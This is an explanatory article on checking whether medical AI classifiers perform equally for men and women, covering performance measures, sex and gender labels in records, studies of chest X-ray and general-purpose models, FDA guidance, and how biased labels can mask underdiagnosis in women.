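# Checking whether a medical AI classifier works equally well for men and women, and what subgroup results can and cannot show

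## What is compared when a classifier is checked by sex or gender

A medical classifier is a computer program that uses information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a voice recording, to sort them into a category, usually "has the disease" or "does not have it". Its developers measure how often it is right on patients whose diagnosis they already know. A single figure for all patients can hide the fact that a classifier works well for men and badly for women, or the reverse, so many developers also compute results for each group and compare them, which is called a subgroup analysis. Researchers typically report it in one short table and a sentence stating that performance was similar.

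### From an image to a diagnosis

Most current classifiers learn from examples. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A program had labelled each image for 14 conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, by reading the radiologists' reports. The researchers used part of the collection to train a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which turned each image into 14 scores, one per condition. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the numbers to bring the next scores closer. The researchers then tested the network on images they had kept out of training. This separation is essential because a formula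 with so many adjustable numbers can fit its training images almost perfectly and still fail on new patients.

The network computes many features between the image and the score. A feature is any quantity a model calculates from its input and uses, or could use, to reach a prediction. In simpler models, developers choose the features by hand. For instance, *EEG recordings during visuo‐attentive task reduce sex bias in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* describes a model that starts from age, years of education, reaction time and a few similar items. In a neural network, training produces the features as rows of unnamed numbers. These can include a quantity that tracks the shape of the chest, and so the patient's sex, even though nobody chose to include it.

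The classifier gives each patient a score, commonly between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the program flags every patient who scores above it and clears the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms.

### Counting errors in men and in women

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 500 men and 500 women, with these invented results:

| | Men | Women |
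|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 80 | 35 |
| Diseased, cleared (missed) | 20 | 15 |
| Healthy, flagged (false alarm) | 40 | 45 |
| Healthy, cleared | 360 | 405 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the disease, here 20% of men (100 of 500) and 10% of women (50 of 500). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags, here 80% for men (80 of 100) and 70% for women (35 of 50). Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 90% for both men (360 of 400) and women (405 of 450). Accuracy is the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly, here 88% for each sex (440 of 500).

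A developer could truthfully report the same accuracy for men and women even if the tool missed three in ten sick women and two in ten sick men. Accuracy combines missed cases and false alarms in proportions that depend on how common the disease is in each group, which is one of several reasons why different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier.

The most common measure in this literature is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every diseased patient scores higher than every healthy one. To compute it by sex, researchers compare diseased women only with healthy women, and diseased men only with healthy men. *TEDDY* (2026), a model that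 forecasts diagnoses in children from their coded medical records, uses this method and excludes records of unknown sex.

Computing the AUC separately within each sex changes what it measures. Suppose a classifier ignores the illness and scores every man above every woman. On the patients in the table, its AUC would be exactly 0.5 within each sex but about 0.60 for everyone pooled, because a larger share of the men are sick.

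Real results look much like the invented ones, with smaller gaps. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* tested three general-purpose AI models on chest X-rays. For an enlarged heart, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.774 in men and 0.744 in women. Its specificity was 49% in men and 41% in women, so it had a higher rate of false alarms among women. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity difference, meaning the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.5 to 16.2 percentage points, so the true gap could be trivial or large.

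### Sex, gender and the column in the file

All of these comparisons need a column that sorts patients into two groups, and it can be hard to tell what that column records. *Sex and Gender Equity in Research* (Heidari, Babor and colleagues, 2016) defines sex as a set of biological attributes, including chromosomes, gene expression, hormone function and anatomy, and gender as socially constructed roles, behaviours and identities. The two are hard to separate in practice. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Sex Trouble*, prefer the term "sex/gender" because how people live and how others treat them also affect their bodies and their health.

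Hospital records rarely distinguish sex from gender. When a record has only a "sex" field, Albert and Delano point out, the entry could be the sex assigned at birth, the category used for billing, or the patient's gender identity. Many transgender patients changed the entry over the years so that doctors would treat them with respect. Some records include more detail, but they are often incomplete. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million adults at Mass General Brigham, a large US hospital system, where staff had recorded legal sex for every patient but gender identity or sex assigned at birth for only 20%. Medical images have the same problem. Their standard format, DICOM, has a "Patient's Sex" field, and DICOM's *Supplement 233* leaves the field's content to hospital policy.

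MIMIC, a widely used database of hospital records from Boston, shows how muddled sex and gender labels can be. Its documentation defines the single-character "gender" column as "the genotypical sex of the patient". Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, found that the article introducing the database calls the same column "administrative gender", and notes that the hospital is very unlikely to have run a genetic test on every patient. The values most likely came from administrative records, although the column is named for a social identity and defined by genetics.

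Papers that call such a field "gender" have often just copied the column name. Larrazabal and colleagues say they used "gender" because the publisher of their X-ray collection did, and add that "sex" could be more accurate, since the images show anatomy. Other authors switch between the two words without noticing, which Albert and Delano call "sex/gender slippage". One of their examples is a 2017 study of suicide risk that reported "gender" as a predictor, although the hospital system that supplied the data only began to collect gender identity that year.

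Some tools already in use also mix the terms for sex and gender. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, reviewed 84 calculators that ask for sex or gender on MDCalc, a popular website for doctors. Fifteen of them ask for gender but offer "male" and "female" as answers.

Labels can also change after a dataset is published. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, found that US agencies had changed "gender" to "sex" in public health datasets. *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a forum post that quotes their letter, gives the count as 106 of 232 datasets. Euronews (2025) reported that it was unclear whether anyone had also altered the numbers.

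For most people the birth, legal and self-described categories are the same, so a comparison of large groups will give about the same result whichever one the column holds. The distinction matters more when researchers go on to explain a difference. Albert and Delano describe a Spanish study of COVID-19 patients that apparently took sex from the hospital record and then explained its findings partly by women's childcare duties, which the record did not cover.

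Heidari and colleagues wrote their definitions as part of the SAGER guidelines, which a panel of 13 experts drew up for the European Association of Science Editors. *The importance of integrating gender differences in nursing research* reports that the World Health Organization has since adopted the guidelines and that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors endorses them. Under SAGER, authors should use "sex" and "gender" as distinct terms and state how they established participants' sex, whether by self-report, examination or genetic test. They should also report results by sex whether or not they find a difference. Authors who did no such analysis should give the reason and discuss what its absence means.

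Under the same advice, however, authors should not run a gender analysis after the fact if the study's design cannot support meaningful conclusions, but they should still publish the raw data for each group. They can do both by reporting the counts so that others can pool them, and by not describing the results as "similar" until there are enough patients to support that claim.

*A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction* (2026) uses the word "sex" and draws no conclusions about gender because its data had only an M/F field. The model was not tested separately in men and women, and the paper warns readers not to take the pooled results as evidence that it works equally well for both.

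### Who a two-way split leaves out

None of the 84 calculators that Deb and colleagues reviewed offers more than two categories for sex or gender. Two categories do not fit many intersex people, whose chromosomes, glands or anatomy do not match the standard pattern for either sex. Albert and Delano cite estimates that intersex people make up 1.7 to 4% of the population, but warn that an exact number is hard to establish. A two-category field also cannot show who is transgender. Zwickl and Cheung (2026), in *Standardising Gender and Sex Data Collection in Clinical Care and Research*, put trans people at about 0.9% of Australians over 16. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 patients would include about nine trans people, far too few for a separate result even if the field identified them.

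The omission matters medically. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection*, a study of electrocardiogram (ECG) classifiers, notes that ECGs from transgender patients on hormone therapy may differ systematically from those of both groups in the data. A classifier could then perform equally well on the "M" and "F" groups but poorly on transgender patients on hormone therapy. Patients who share a label can also differ from each other, as Albert and Delano note of women before and after menopause, who are all labelled "F" but have quite different oestrogen levels.

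DICOM (2026) now has optional fields for gender identity and for the sex characteristics relevant to a particular clinical use, but older collections do not have them. SAGER makes no explicit recommendations for gender-diverse people, and Heidari and colleagues concede that most studies will be too small to detect differences in these groups.

### Three claims that rest on the split

Developers use separate results for men and women to support three claims: that the tool serves both equally well, that its training data were fair, and that the features it learned are not specific to one sex. The first claim is about patients, the second about how the data were collected, and the third about what the model computes. Each needs different evidence, even when developers cite the same two numbers for all three.

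The most common claim is that a classifier works equally well for men and women, and it is also the most loosely worded. *Bionic Wearable ECG with Multimodal Large Language Models* reports an AUC of 0.945 in men and 0.942 in women for detecting poor blood supply to the heart, and concludes that the method avoids gender bias. *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research*, a review of models for rheumatoid arthritis, describes a study that reported an AUC of 0.83 in 29 men and 0.77 in 117 women and called the results "similar" without running a statistical test. Both studies offer the same sort of reassurance, although the gap is 0.003 in the first and 0.06 in the second.

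*NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data*, which concerns recordings for remote assessment of Parkinson's disease, reports speech error rates of 15.9% in men and 22.8% in women and calls performance "comparable". It also cautions that the analysis is preliminary and does not prove fairness.

The claim about training data usually starts from experiments that deliberately make the data unfair. In a liver cancer study, *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, a model trained only on male patients had an AUC of 0.927 in men and 0.834 in women. Larrazabal and colleagues varied the sex mix of their X-rays and found that when one sex made up only a quarter of the training images, the model did significantly worse on that sex than a model trained on an even mix. A developer who finds no gap between the sexes may then infer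 the reverse, that the training data were fair.

The claim about features concerns the model's inner workings most directly, and "not sex-specific" can mean more than one thing. The liver cancer study inferred from its drop in AUC that the model may have learned some features that work only in men and others only in women. The Alzheimer's study trained separate classifiers for men and women to assess whether its brain-wave features were sex-specific. With clinical information alone, the AUC was 0.72 for men and 0.63 for women, and the study reports that adding the brain-wave features removed the imbalance.

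*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* examines a different problem in photoacoustic tomography, which makes images from the sound that tissue gives off when a laser pulse warms it. From images of the calf muscle, one classifier identified the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.75, and another identified peripheral artery disease with an AUC of 0.79. Sex was almost as easy to identify as the disease, so a model trained to detect the disease could end up relying partly on sex.

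## The view that results in each sex are the test that matters

Many researchers, and the US Food and Drug Administration, treat separate results for men and women as the central evidence on whether a classifier works for both. They reason that errors harm patients whatever caused them. As Rafferty and Rajan (2025) note in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, a missed pneumonia can delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Anyone with a set of patients whose diagnoses are known can count these errors separately for men and women.

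A single score for all patients cannot replace separate results for men and women. Suppose that 80% of patients with a disease are men, and that a classifier catches 90% of the men who have it but only 60% of the women. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, and a doctor who sees only that figure will not know that it misses four in ten women with the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies sell them, makes the same argument in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It adds that poor performance in one group could make a device unsafe for that group, which may narrow the range of patients the device is meant for.

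A hospital can also run the test on a commercial product without seeing the training data or understanding how the network works. The test can detect a disadvantage to women whether the developer trained on too few of them, chose a threshold that suits men, or made a mistake nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't explain the gaps it finds, so the developer may not know how to close them. But a hospital deciding whether to use a tool on its own patients needs to know the error rates first.

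### Training on one sex and testing on the other

Larrazabal and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of check by training many classifiers, varying the sex mix of the training images and keeping other things as equal as they could. Testing one finished classifier would have shown only whether that classifier performed differently for men and women.

They used two public collections. In the chest X-rays described earlier, which come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 56.5% of the images show men. CheXpert, the other collection, has 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients, of which 60% are male. For each experiment, a program drew men's and women's images at random, with the same number of cases of each condition in both sets. Otherwise, a model trained on men might do better simply because its training set contained more pneumonia cases. Each split had 48,568 images from the NIH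 collection or 27,147 from CheXpert.

The main network was DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer image-recognition design already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The researchers trained one copy on men only and another on women only, then computed each copy's AUC separately for men and women. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits, because a single split can favour one model by luck.

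The men-only model did better than the women-only model on men, but worse on women. The same pattern appeared in CheXpert and with two other network designs. It is hard to explain this by women's X-rays being more difficult to read, because that would give the women-only model no reason to do worse than the men-only model on men. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the lower performance on the other sex to anatomical differences, which make the X-rays unlike those the network was trained on, but they did not test this explanation separately.

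A developer who trained and tested only on men would have seen an acceptable AUC, and the problem would have appeared only once the classifier was in clinical use.

The researchers then trained models on sets in which women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images. As already described, performance fell when one sex supplied only a quarter of the images, so partial imbalance can do damage as well as complete exclusion.

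Larrazabal and colleagues' most useful finding is that models trained on equal numbers of men and women showed no significant difference in performance on men from models trained only on men, even though a balanced set contains half as many men as a men-only set of the same size. The same was true for women. The researchers concluded that variety in the training images gives a network extra information, and that a balanced dataset served both sexes best. If that is right, nobody has to choose between the interests of men and women when collecting data, and regulators can ask for balance without making diagnosis worse for either sex.

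That conclusion is less secure than the finding about single-sex training. The study counted a difference as significant only if the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large when none exists, was below 0.01, so it could have missed a small loss for men. The 20 runs also drew on the same pool of patients, so they show that the result is repeatable within a collection, but not that it will hold at another hospital. The study reported AUC, which does not measure how many sick women a tool in use would miss.

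### Missed COVID-19 in women

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) did count missed cases, in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*. They took ten published designs for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays and trained each one afresh on 20,515 images from 25 UK hospital centres. They tested the models on 11,204 images from the Leeds hospitals, whose patients they had excluded from training. A positive laboratory test within a few weeks of the X-ray counted as COVID-19.

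The ten models had higher AUCs in men than in women, and the gap was statistically significant in five of them. The models also missed a larger share of COVID-19 cases in women. One of the better designs, trained on images cropped to the lungs, missed 25% of infected men and 38% of infected women.

Harkness and colleagues checked two possible reasons for the gap. Other kinds of pneumonia look much like COVID-19 on an X-ray and might have been more common in one sex, so they removed patients with other pneumonias and compared again. The gap remained in all but one of the models. They also cropped the images to the lungs, which removes text markers and other clutter at the edges that a network might use as clues, but this did not close the gap either.

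They think the most plausible explanation is that men tend to have more severe COVID-19, and that severe disease is easier to see. Results from their best model support the second point. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, where radiologists had graded severity, the model missed about 94% of the mild cases, 70% of the moderate ones and 33% of the severe ones. But the severity grades came from Spain and the comparison of men and women came from Leeds, so the study could not compare men and women whose disease was equally severe.

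On the view that results in each sex are the test, it makes little difference to patients which explanation is right, because an infected woman whose X-ray the tool clears is no better off for having mild disease. A good reply is that the same model missed 99% of infected patients whose X-rays had looked normal to radiologists, and no reader, human or machine, could be expected to find signs that are not there. A count of errors by sex combines these cases with the ones a better classifier would have caught. To separate them, a researcher would need to compare the tool with radiologists reading the same men's and women's X-rays, which would show whether women lose out because of the tool or because of the limits of an X-ray.

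### The same gap in three public collections

In their audit, Rafferty and Rajan trained a network on each of several large X-ray collections and tested it on held-out patients from the same source. In all three collections that record the patient's sex, the AUC was higher for men: 0.853 against 0.798 in CheXpert, 0.933 against 0.901 in the NIH collection, and 0.958 against 0.913 in PadChest, from a hospital in Spain.

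Rafferty and Rajan conclude that models do best on the groups that supply the most data, but their figures for sex only partly fit that conclusion. CheXpert has the largest share of men (65.6% of the images they used) and the largest gap in results between the sexes. However, PadChest has slightly more women than men (52.9% women), and its gap is wider than the one in the NIH collection, where men are the majority. A shortage of women therefore can't explain women's lower results in PadChest, which is evidence against the idea that balancing the data by sex would fully close the gap.

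With a fixed threshold for each condition, the network's sensitivity in CheXpert was slightly higher for women than for men (78% against 75%), but its specificity was much lower (57% against 80%). These figures do not translate directly into missed disease and false alarms, because they are averages over six labels. One of the six is "no finding", for which a positive result means that the X-ray looks normal. The lower specificity therefore does not necessarily mean that the classifier raises far more false alarms in women.

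Some of these averages also rest on very few images. After filtering, PadChest had only 48 images of a collapsed lung, and the researchers set aside a tenth of the patients for testing. That leaves about five such images to divide between men and women, yet the condition makes up a sixth of the average. The audit gives no confidence intervals for the results by sex. The gaps are in the same direction in all three collections, which is some evidence of a real difference, but their exact sizes are not reliable.

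A more basic difficulty is whether errors can be counted at all. A classifier makes an "error" when it disagrees with the label, and the labels in these collections come mostly from programs that read radiologists' reports. Rafferty and Rajan asked two board-certified radiologists whether they agreed with the labels on 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. The radiologists agreed with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels, and with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels. Agreement was especially low for pneumonia in CheXpert, at 35% and 15%.

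The sample had equal numbers for each label, so these are not error rates for the full collections, and the two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images. Even so, a good share of the errors counted in a subgroup table may be mistakes in the labels. If those mistakes are equally common for men and women, they will mostly make the comparison less clear. If a labeling program misreads women's reports more often than men's, the mistakes can create a gap that the classifier did not cause or hide one that it did.

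### General-purpose models in 2026

Researchers now run the same check on AI models that weren't built for medicine. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, by radiologists at the University of Oldenburg in Germany, covers OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March and April 2026 the radiologists sent each model chest X-rays from CheXpert, without telling it the patient's sex, and asked whether a particular finding was present and how confident the model was, from 0 to 100.

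They designed the test to compare men and women. For each of three findings (an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs), they chose 1,500 images, with 375 each of men with the finding, men without it, women with it and women without it. They also matched men and women roughly by age. Equal groups give equally precise results for both sexes, and equal base rates remove one common reason why results differ. The table gives the AUC in each sex and the difference (men minus women), with 95% confidence intervals.

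| Finding | Model | AUC, men | AUC, women | Difference in AUC | Difference in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | GPT-5.4 | 0.865 | 0.852 | +0.013 (−0.024 to +0.051) | −0.013 (−0.034 to +0.007) |
| Enlarged heart | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.756 | 0.729 | +0.027 (−0.019 to +0.077) | +0.032 (−0.029 to +0.094) |
| Enlarged heart | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.774 | 0.744 | +0.030 (−0.015 to +0.077) | +0.088 (+0.015 to +0.162) |
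| Fluid in the lungs | GPT-5.4 | 0.852 | 0.821 | +0.031 (−0.006 to +0.067) | +0.005 (0.000 to +0.014) |
| Fluid in the lungs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.783 | 0.738 | +0.045 (−0.003 to +0.089) | +0.075 (+0.004 to +0.147) |
| Fluid in the lungs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.749 | 0.742 | +0.007 (−0.040 to +0.051) | +0.045 (−0.016 to +0.110) |
| Fluid around the lungs | GPT-5.4 | 0.878 | 0.889 | −0.011 (−0.045 to +0.022) | −0.016 (−0.037 to +0.004) |
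| Fluid around the lungs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.696 | 0.699 | −0.002 (−0.053 to +0.050) | +0.008 (−0.043 to +0.058) |
| Fluid around the lungs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.759 | 0.781 | −0.022 (−0.068 to +0.023) | +0.003 (−0.050 to +0.057) |

All nine intervals for the difference in AUC include zero, as do all nine for sensitivity, which the table leaves out. Two of the intervals for specificity clearly exclude zero. One is for Gemini on an enlarged heart, described earlier. The other is for Claude on fluid in the lungs, where it correctly cleared 50% of the men without the finding but only 42% of the women without it.

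Two clear differences out of 27 comparisons are weak evidence that the models work differently for men and women. If they worked equally well for both, about one interval in twenty would still exclude zero by chance, or one or two of the 27. However, all three models had higher AUCs in men for both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, as in the audit of public collections. That is suggestive, but the models read the same images, so the six results are not independent. Even with 750 patients of each sex, the intervals are too wide to rule out differences that would matter to patients. For Claude and fluid in the lungs, the data are compatible with no gap in AUC and with one of almost 0.09.

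Comparing men with women can also overlook a model that misses most cases in both. GPT-5.4 had the highest AUC for every finding, but it almost never classified a finding as present. For fluid in the lungs, it detected about 20 of 375 affected men (5.3%) and 12 of 375 affected women (3.2%). The difference is two percentage points and its interval includes zero, so a developer could honestly report similar sensitivity in both sexes, even though the model missed about 95% of the cases in each. A check by sex protects patients only if somebody also checks whether the results are good enough for either group.

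The Oldenburg radiologists conclude that none of the three models is suitable for reading chest X-rays on its own. They add that the companies do not disclose their training data. CheXpert is public, so the models may have been trained on some of these X-rays. An outside test of errors cannot rule that out.

### What the FDA asks for

In 2020 Larrazabal and colleagues complained that the FDA's guidelines for computer-aided detection tools did not list sex or gender among the traits developers should use to describe their patients. But the FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends that companies collect evidence on whether a device benefits groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age to a similar degree, and break down test results by the relevant patient characteristics. If a company's data lack one of these characteristics, the draft says the company should explain why and justify using the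 data anyway. It also suggests that testing at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, because data from a single hospital generally don't represent the patients who will use the device.

None of this is compulsory. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that a company can take another approach if it meets the requirements of the law. The document is also still a draft, which the FDA issued for comment in January 2025. The work plan of the agency's device centre, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency will publish if it has the resources. In October 2026, the FDA moved it up to its top priorities for the following 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

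The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative models, such as GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of medical devices built on these models, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to Taylor, a draft guidance on generative AI is also among its priorities for the coming year.

The 2025 draft argues strongly for testing by subgroup, but it also warns that a model can learn a misleading pattern from its training data. If patients of one sex were more likely to have the disease in those data, the model may treat sex itself as a sign of illness. The FDA adds that a test is only as useful as its data. Test patients from the same source as the training patients are likely to show the same link between sex and disease, so a model that relies on that link can still produce good results.

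## The view that equal results mean little without knowing how the data arose

Other researchers agree that errors harm patients, but doubt that a performance gap between men and women, or the absence of one, reveals much on its own about a classifier. They base this partly on the FDA's warning about test data. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) also argue that even with unlimited data, correct labels and a representative set of patients, the best possible model for each group will usually perform better for some groups than others, because the groups themselves differ.

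### How the best possible model can do worse for men

Suppose a model knows every patient's true risk of having a disease. Half of the women have a risk of 10% and the other half 90%. Half of the men have a risk of 30% and the other half 70%. The model flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. With 1,000 patients of each sex, the results would be:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 450 | 350 |
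| Diseased, cleared (missed) | 50 | 150 |
| Healthy, flagged (false alarm) | 50 | 150 |
| Healthy, cleared | 450 | 350 |

Sensitivity is 90% for women and 70% for men, specificity has the same gap, and the AUC is 0.90 against 0.70. Yet every score is correct, and the threshold and the 50% base rate are the same for both sexes. The model does worse for men because their risks lie closer to 50%, meaning its inputs separate sick men from healthy men less well. No model with the same inputs could make fewer errors.

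A developer could still make the model catch the same share of sick men and sick women. To catch 90% of the sick men, the model would also have to flag two-thirds of the men at 30% risk, and specificity for men would fall from 70% to about 23%. The developer could instead make the model miss more sick women, which researchers call "levelling down". Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, consider this especially undesirable in health care.

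If the best model takes sex into account, a given score means the same risk for men and women. Among patients with a score of 70%, for example, 70% of the men and 70% of the women have the disease. Pfohl and colleagues show that this generally doesn't make sensitivity and specificity equal between the sexes, so a developer usually has to choose between scores that mean the same risk and equal sensitivity and specificity.

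### Four ways in which men and women can differ

Pfohl and colleagues sort the differences between groups into four basic kinds, which they call shifts. The kind of shift determines which patients a researcher can fairly compare. In the table, "the same result" means the same performance on average, for a model that does not receive the patient's sex as an input.

| Shift | What differs between the sexes | What is the same | Who should get the same result |
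|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs, such as age | The risk at any given inputs | Men and women with the same inputs |
| Outcome | The risk at any given inputs | The inputs | No such group in general |
| Label | The base rate | How the disease looks | Men and women with the same diagnosis |
| Presentation | How the disease looks | The base rate | No such group in general |

For outcome and presentation shift, a comparison becomes stable if the model also takes sex into account and is the best possible model. Men and women with the same score should then get the same result.

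*High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) describes 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks in Edinburgh. The women were 69 on average and the men 63, and 17% of the women smoked, compared with 34% of the men. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from age and smoking, and a 65-year-old smoker has the same risk whether male or female. The model's overall sensitivity could still differ between the sexes because the women are older and smoke less, which is an example of covariate shift.

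Outcome shift arises when something missing from the model's inputs affects one sex more. Petersen and colleagues give the example of hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women and matter for many diagnoses. If the records omit hormone levels, a man and a woman with identical records can have different risks.

For label shift, suppose that an infection is more common among the men at a clinic than among the women, but raises the same blood marker by the same amount in both. Sick men and sick women then get the same distribution of scores, as do healthy men and healthy women, so sensitivity and specificity are equal for both sexes. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the usual subgroup table should show equal results. It should show them for a bad model as well as a good one, so they are not evidence of quality. The results also stop being equal if the developer gives the model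 the patient's sex, because the model will then raise men's scores to reflect their higher base rate.

Label shift in this strict sense cannot hold for chest X-rays, because it requires healthy men and healthy women to look alike to the model. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained networks to identify a patient's sex from chest X-rays and reached AUCs of 0.98 on CheXpert and 0.99 on MIMIC. Equal sensitivity for men and women on such images would therefore be something of a coincidence.

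The Edinburgh patients also illustrate presentation shift. The best available test identified a heart attack of the usual type in 22% of the women and 21% of the men. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly from troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Among patients with a heart attack or a threatened one, the median peak troponin level was 50 nanograms per litre in women and 1,230 in men. A model that relied on troponin and treated both sexes alike would detect heart attacks far more easily in men.

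Real data usually combine several shifts, and the table does not give the size of each. It does show that a developer who expects equal sensitivity by default is assuming label shift, usually without checking for it.

### The weighted comparison

A researcher who suspects a particular difference can check whether it accounts for a gap. Pfohl and colleagues propose a method that adjusts the whole test population to resemble one group and then compares the two. Take an invented test set of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, in which 800 of the women but only 400 of the men are over 65. The classifier is right for 70% of older patients and 90% of younger ones, regardless of sex. Its accuracy is therefore 74% for women and 82% for men. To find out whether age explains this gap, the researcher would:

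1. Choose what to hold constant, here age. It could also be all of the model's inputs, the diagnosis or the score.
2. Estimate how likely a patient of each age is to be a woman. This is 67% for older patients (800 of 1,200) and 25% for younger ones (200 of 800). With many inputs, the researcher trains a second model to make the estimate.
3. Weight every patient in the test set, men included, by that probability. The 1,200 older patients now count as 800 and the 800 younger ones as 200, which is the age mix of the women.
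4. Compute the accuracy of this weighted population, which is 74%, and subtract it from the women's own accuracy.

The difference is zero, so the age mix accounts for the whole gap. If the classifier were right for only 60% of the older women, and still for 70% of the older men, the women's accuracy would be 66% and the weighted figure 68.7%. Age would then explain only part of the gap, leaving a difference of 2.7 points. That difference is small compared with the ten-point gap among older patients because women are two-thirds of those patients, so their lower accuracy also lowers the weighted figure.

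The method tests whether knowing a patient's sex gives any further information about their score and diagnosis once the chosen quantity is known. Pfohl and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the difference by resampling the test patients 10,000 times. An interval that excludes zero is evidence that the sexes differ in something besides the chosen quantity.

However, a difference of zero does not show that the model is sound. Suppose the classifier in the example is poor on older patients only because its training data contained few of them, and a better classifier would be right for 85% of them. With the better classifier, accuracy would be 86% for women and 88% for men, and the gap would shrink from eight points to two. The weighted comparison gives zero for both classifiers, although the first has a fault that lowers accuracy much more for women than for men. Pfohl and colleagues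 acknowledge this. If men and women with the same inputs have the same risk, even a very bad model that ignores sex will show no difference when the researcher holds the inputs constant.

Holding the score constant has a similar weakness. In the example with known risks, a model could give every man a score of 50%. Half of the men are sick, so the score would be correct on average and the model would pass the test, even though it could not distinguish sick men from healthy ones.

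If the researcher holds the whole chest X-ray constant, the second model will classify nearly every woman correctly, giving women weights close to 1 and men weights close to 0. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of women, so the difference will be near zero whatever the classifier does. The researcher therefore has to hold something coarser constant, such as age or disease severity, and choosing it takes medical knowledge. Another option is to resample the test set until the men and women in it match.

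The evidence for the method is mostly mathematical. Pfohl and colleagues checked their predictions on simulated data, with one numerical input, two groups and 20,000 test cases for each kind of shift, and the results generally agreed with the theory. They also used California census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance, and divided the results by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps for income than for insurance. The true causes of those gaps are unknown, so this experiment could show that the method is practical, but not that it gives the right answer. None of the experiments used medical images or compared men with women.

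### Equal results that reassure falsely

The discussion so far assumes that the labels are correct and the patients representative. If either assumption fails, a subgroup analysis can show equal results for a classifier that serves women badly.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, raised this problem about a study that trained and tested chest X-ray classifiers on random splits of the same collections. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the records will label some of its sick patients as healthy, and a model trained on those records will learn to miss such patients too. The test set contains the same mistakes, so the model's misses are scored as correct and the results show no gap between the groups. A fair model that recognised the missed patients would seem to raise too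 many false alarms in that group.

In the Edinburgh study, doctors had diagnosed heart attacks using the same troponin threshold, 50 nanograms per litre, for men and women. Shah and colleagues measured the same patients with a more sensitive test and applied thresholds of 16 for women and 34 for men, which reflect the levels found in healthy people. By the new criteria, 111 women and 131 men had had a heart attack of the usual type. The old threshold had identified 117 of those men but only 55 of the women.

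A classifier that learned the old diagnoses perfectly would have 100% sensitivity for both sexes when tested on the old labels, and its developer could report complete equality. Measured by the new criteria, it would catch 89% of the men's heart attacks and 50% of the women's. A second classifier that got every patient right by the new criteria would look biased when tested on the old labels. Its specificity would be 97% for men but 86% for women, because 56 of its correct diagnoses in women would be counted as false alarms.

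The new labels seem to be better. Within a year, 25% of the women identified only by the new criteria had died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of the women identified by both criteria and 4% of the women with no heart attack. The 25% represents only 14 of 56 women, but the difference between 25% and 4% is unlikely to be due to chance.

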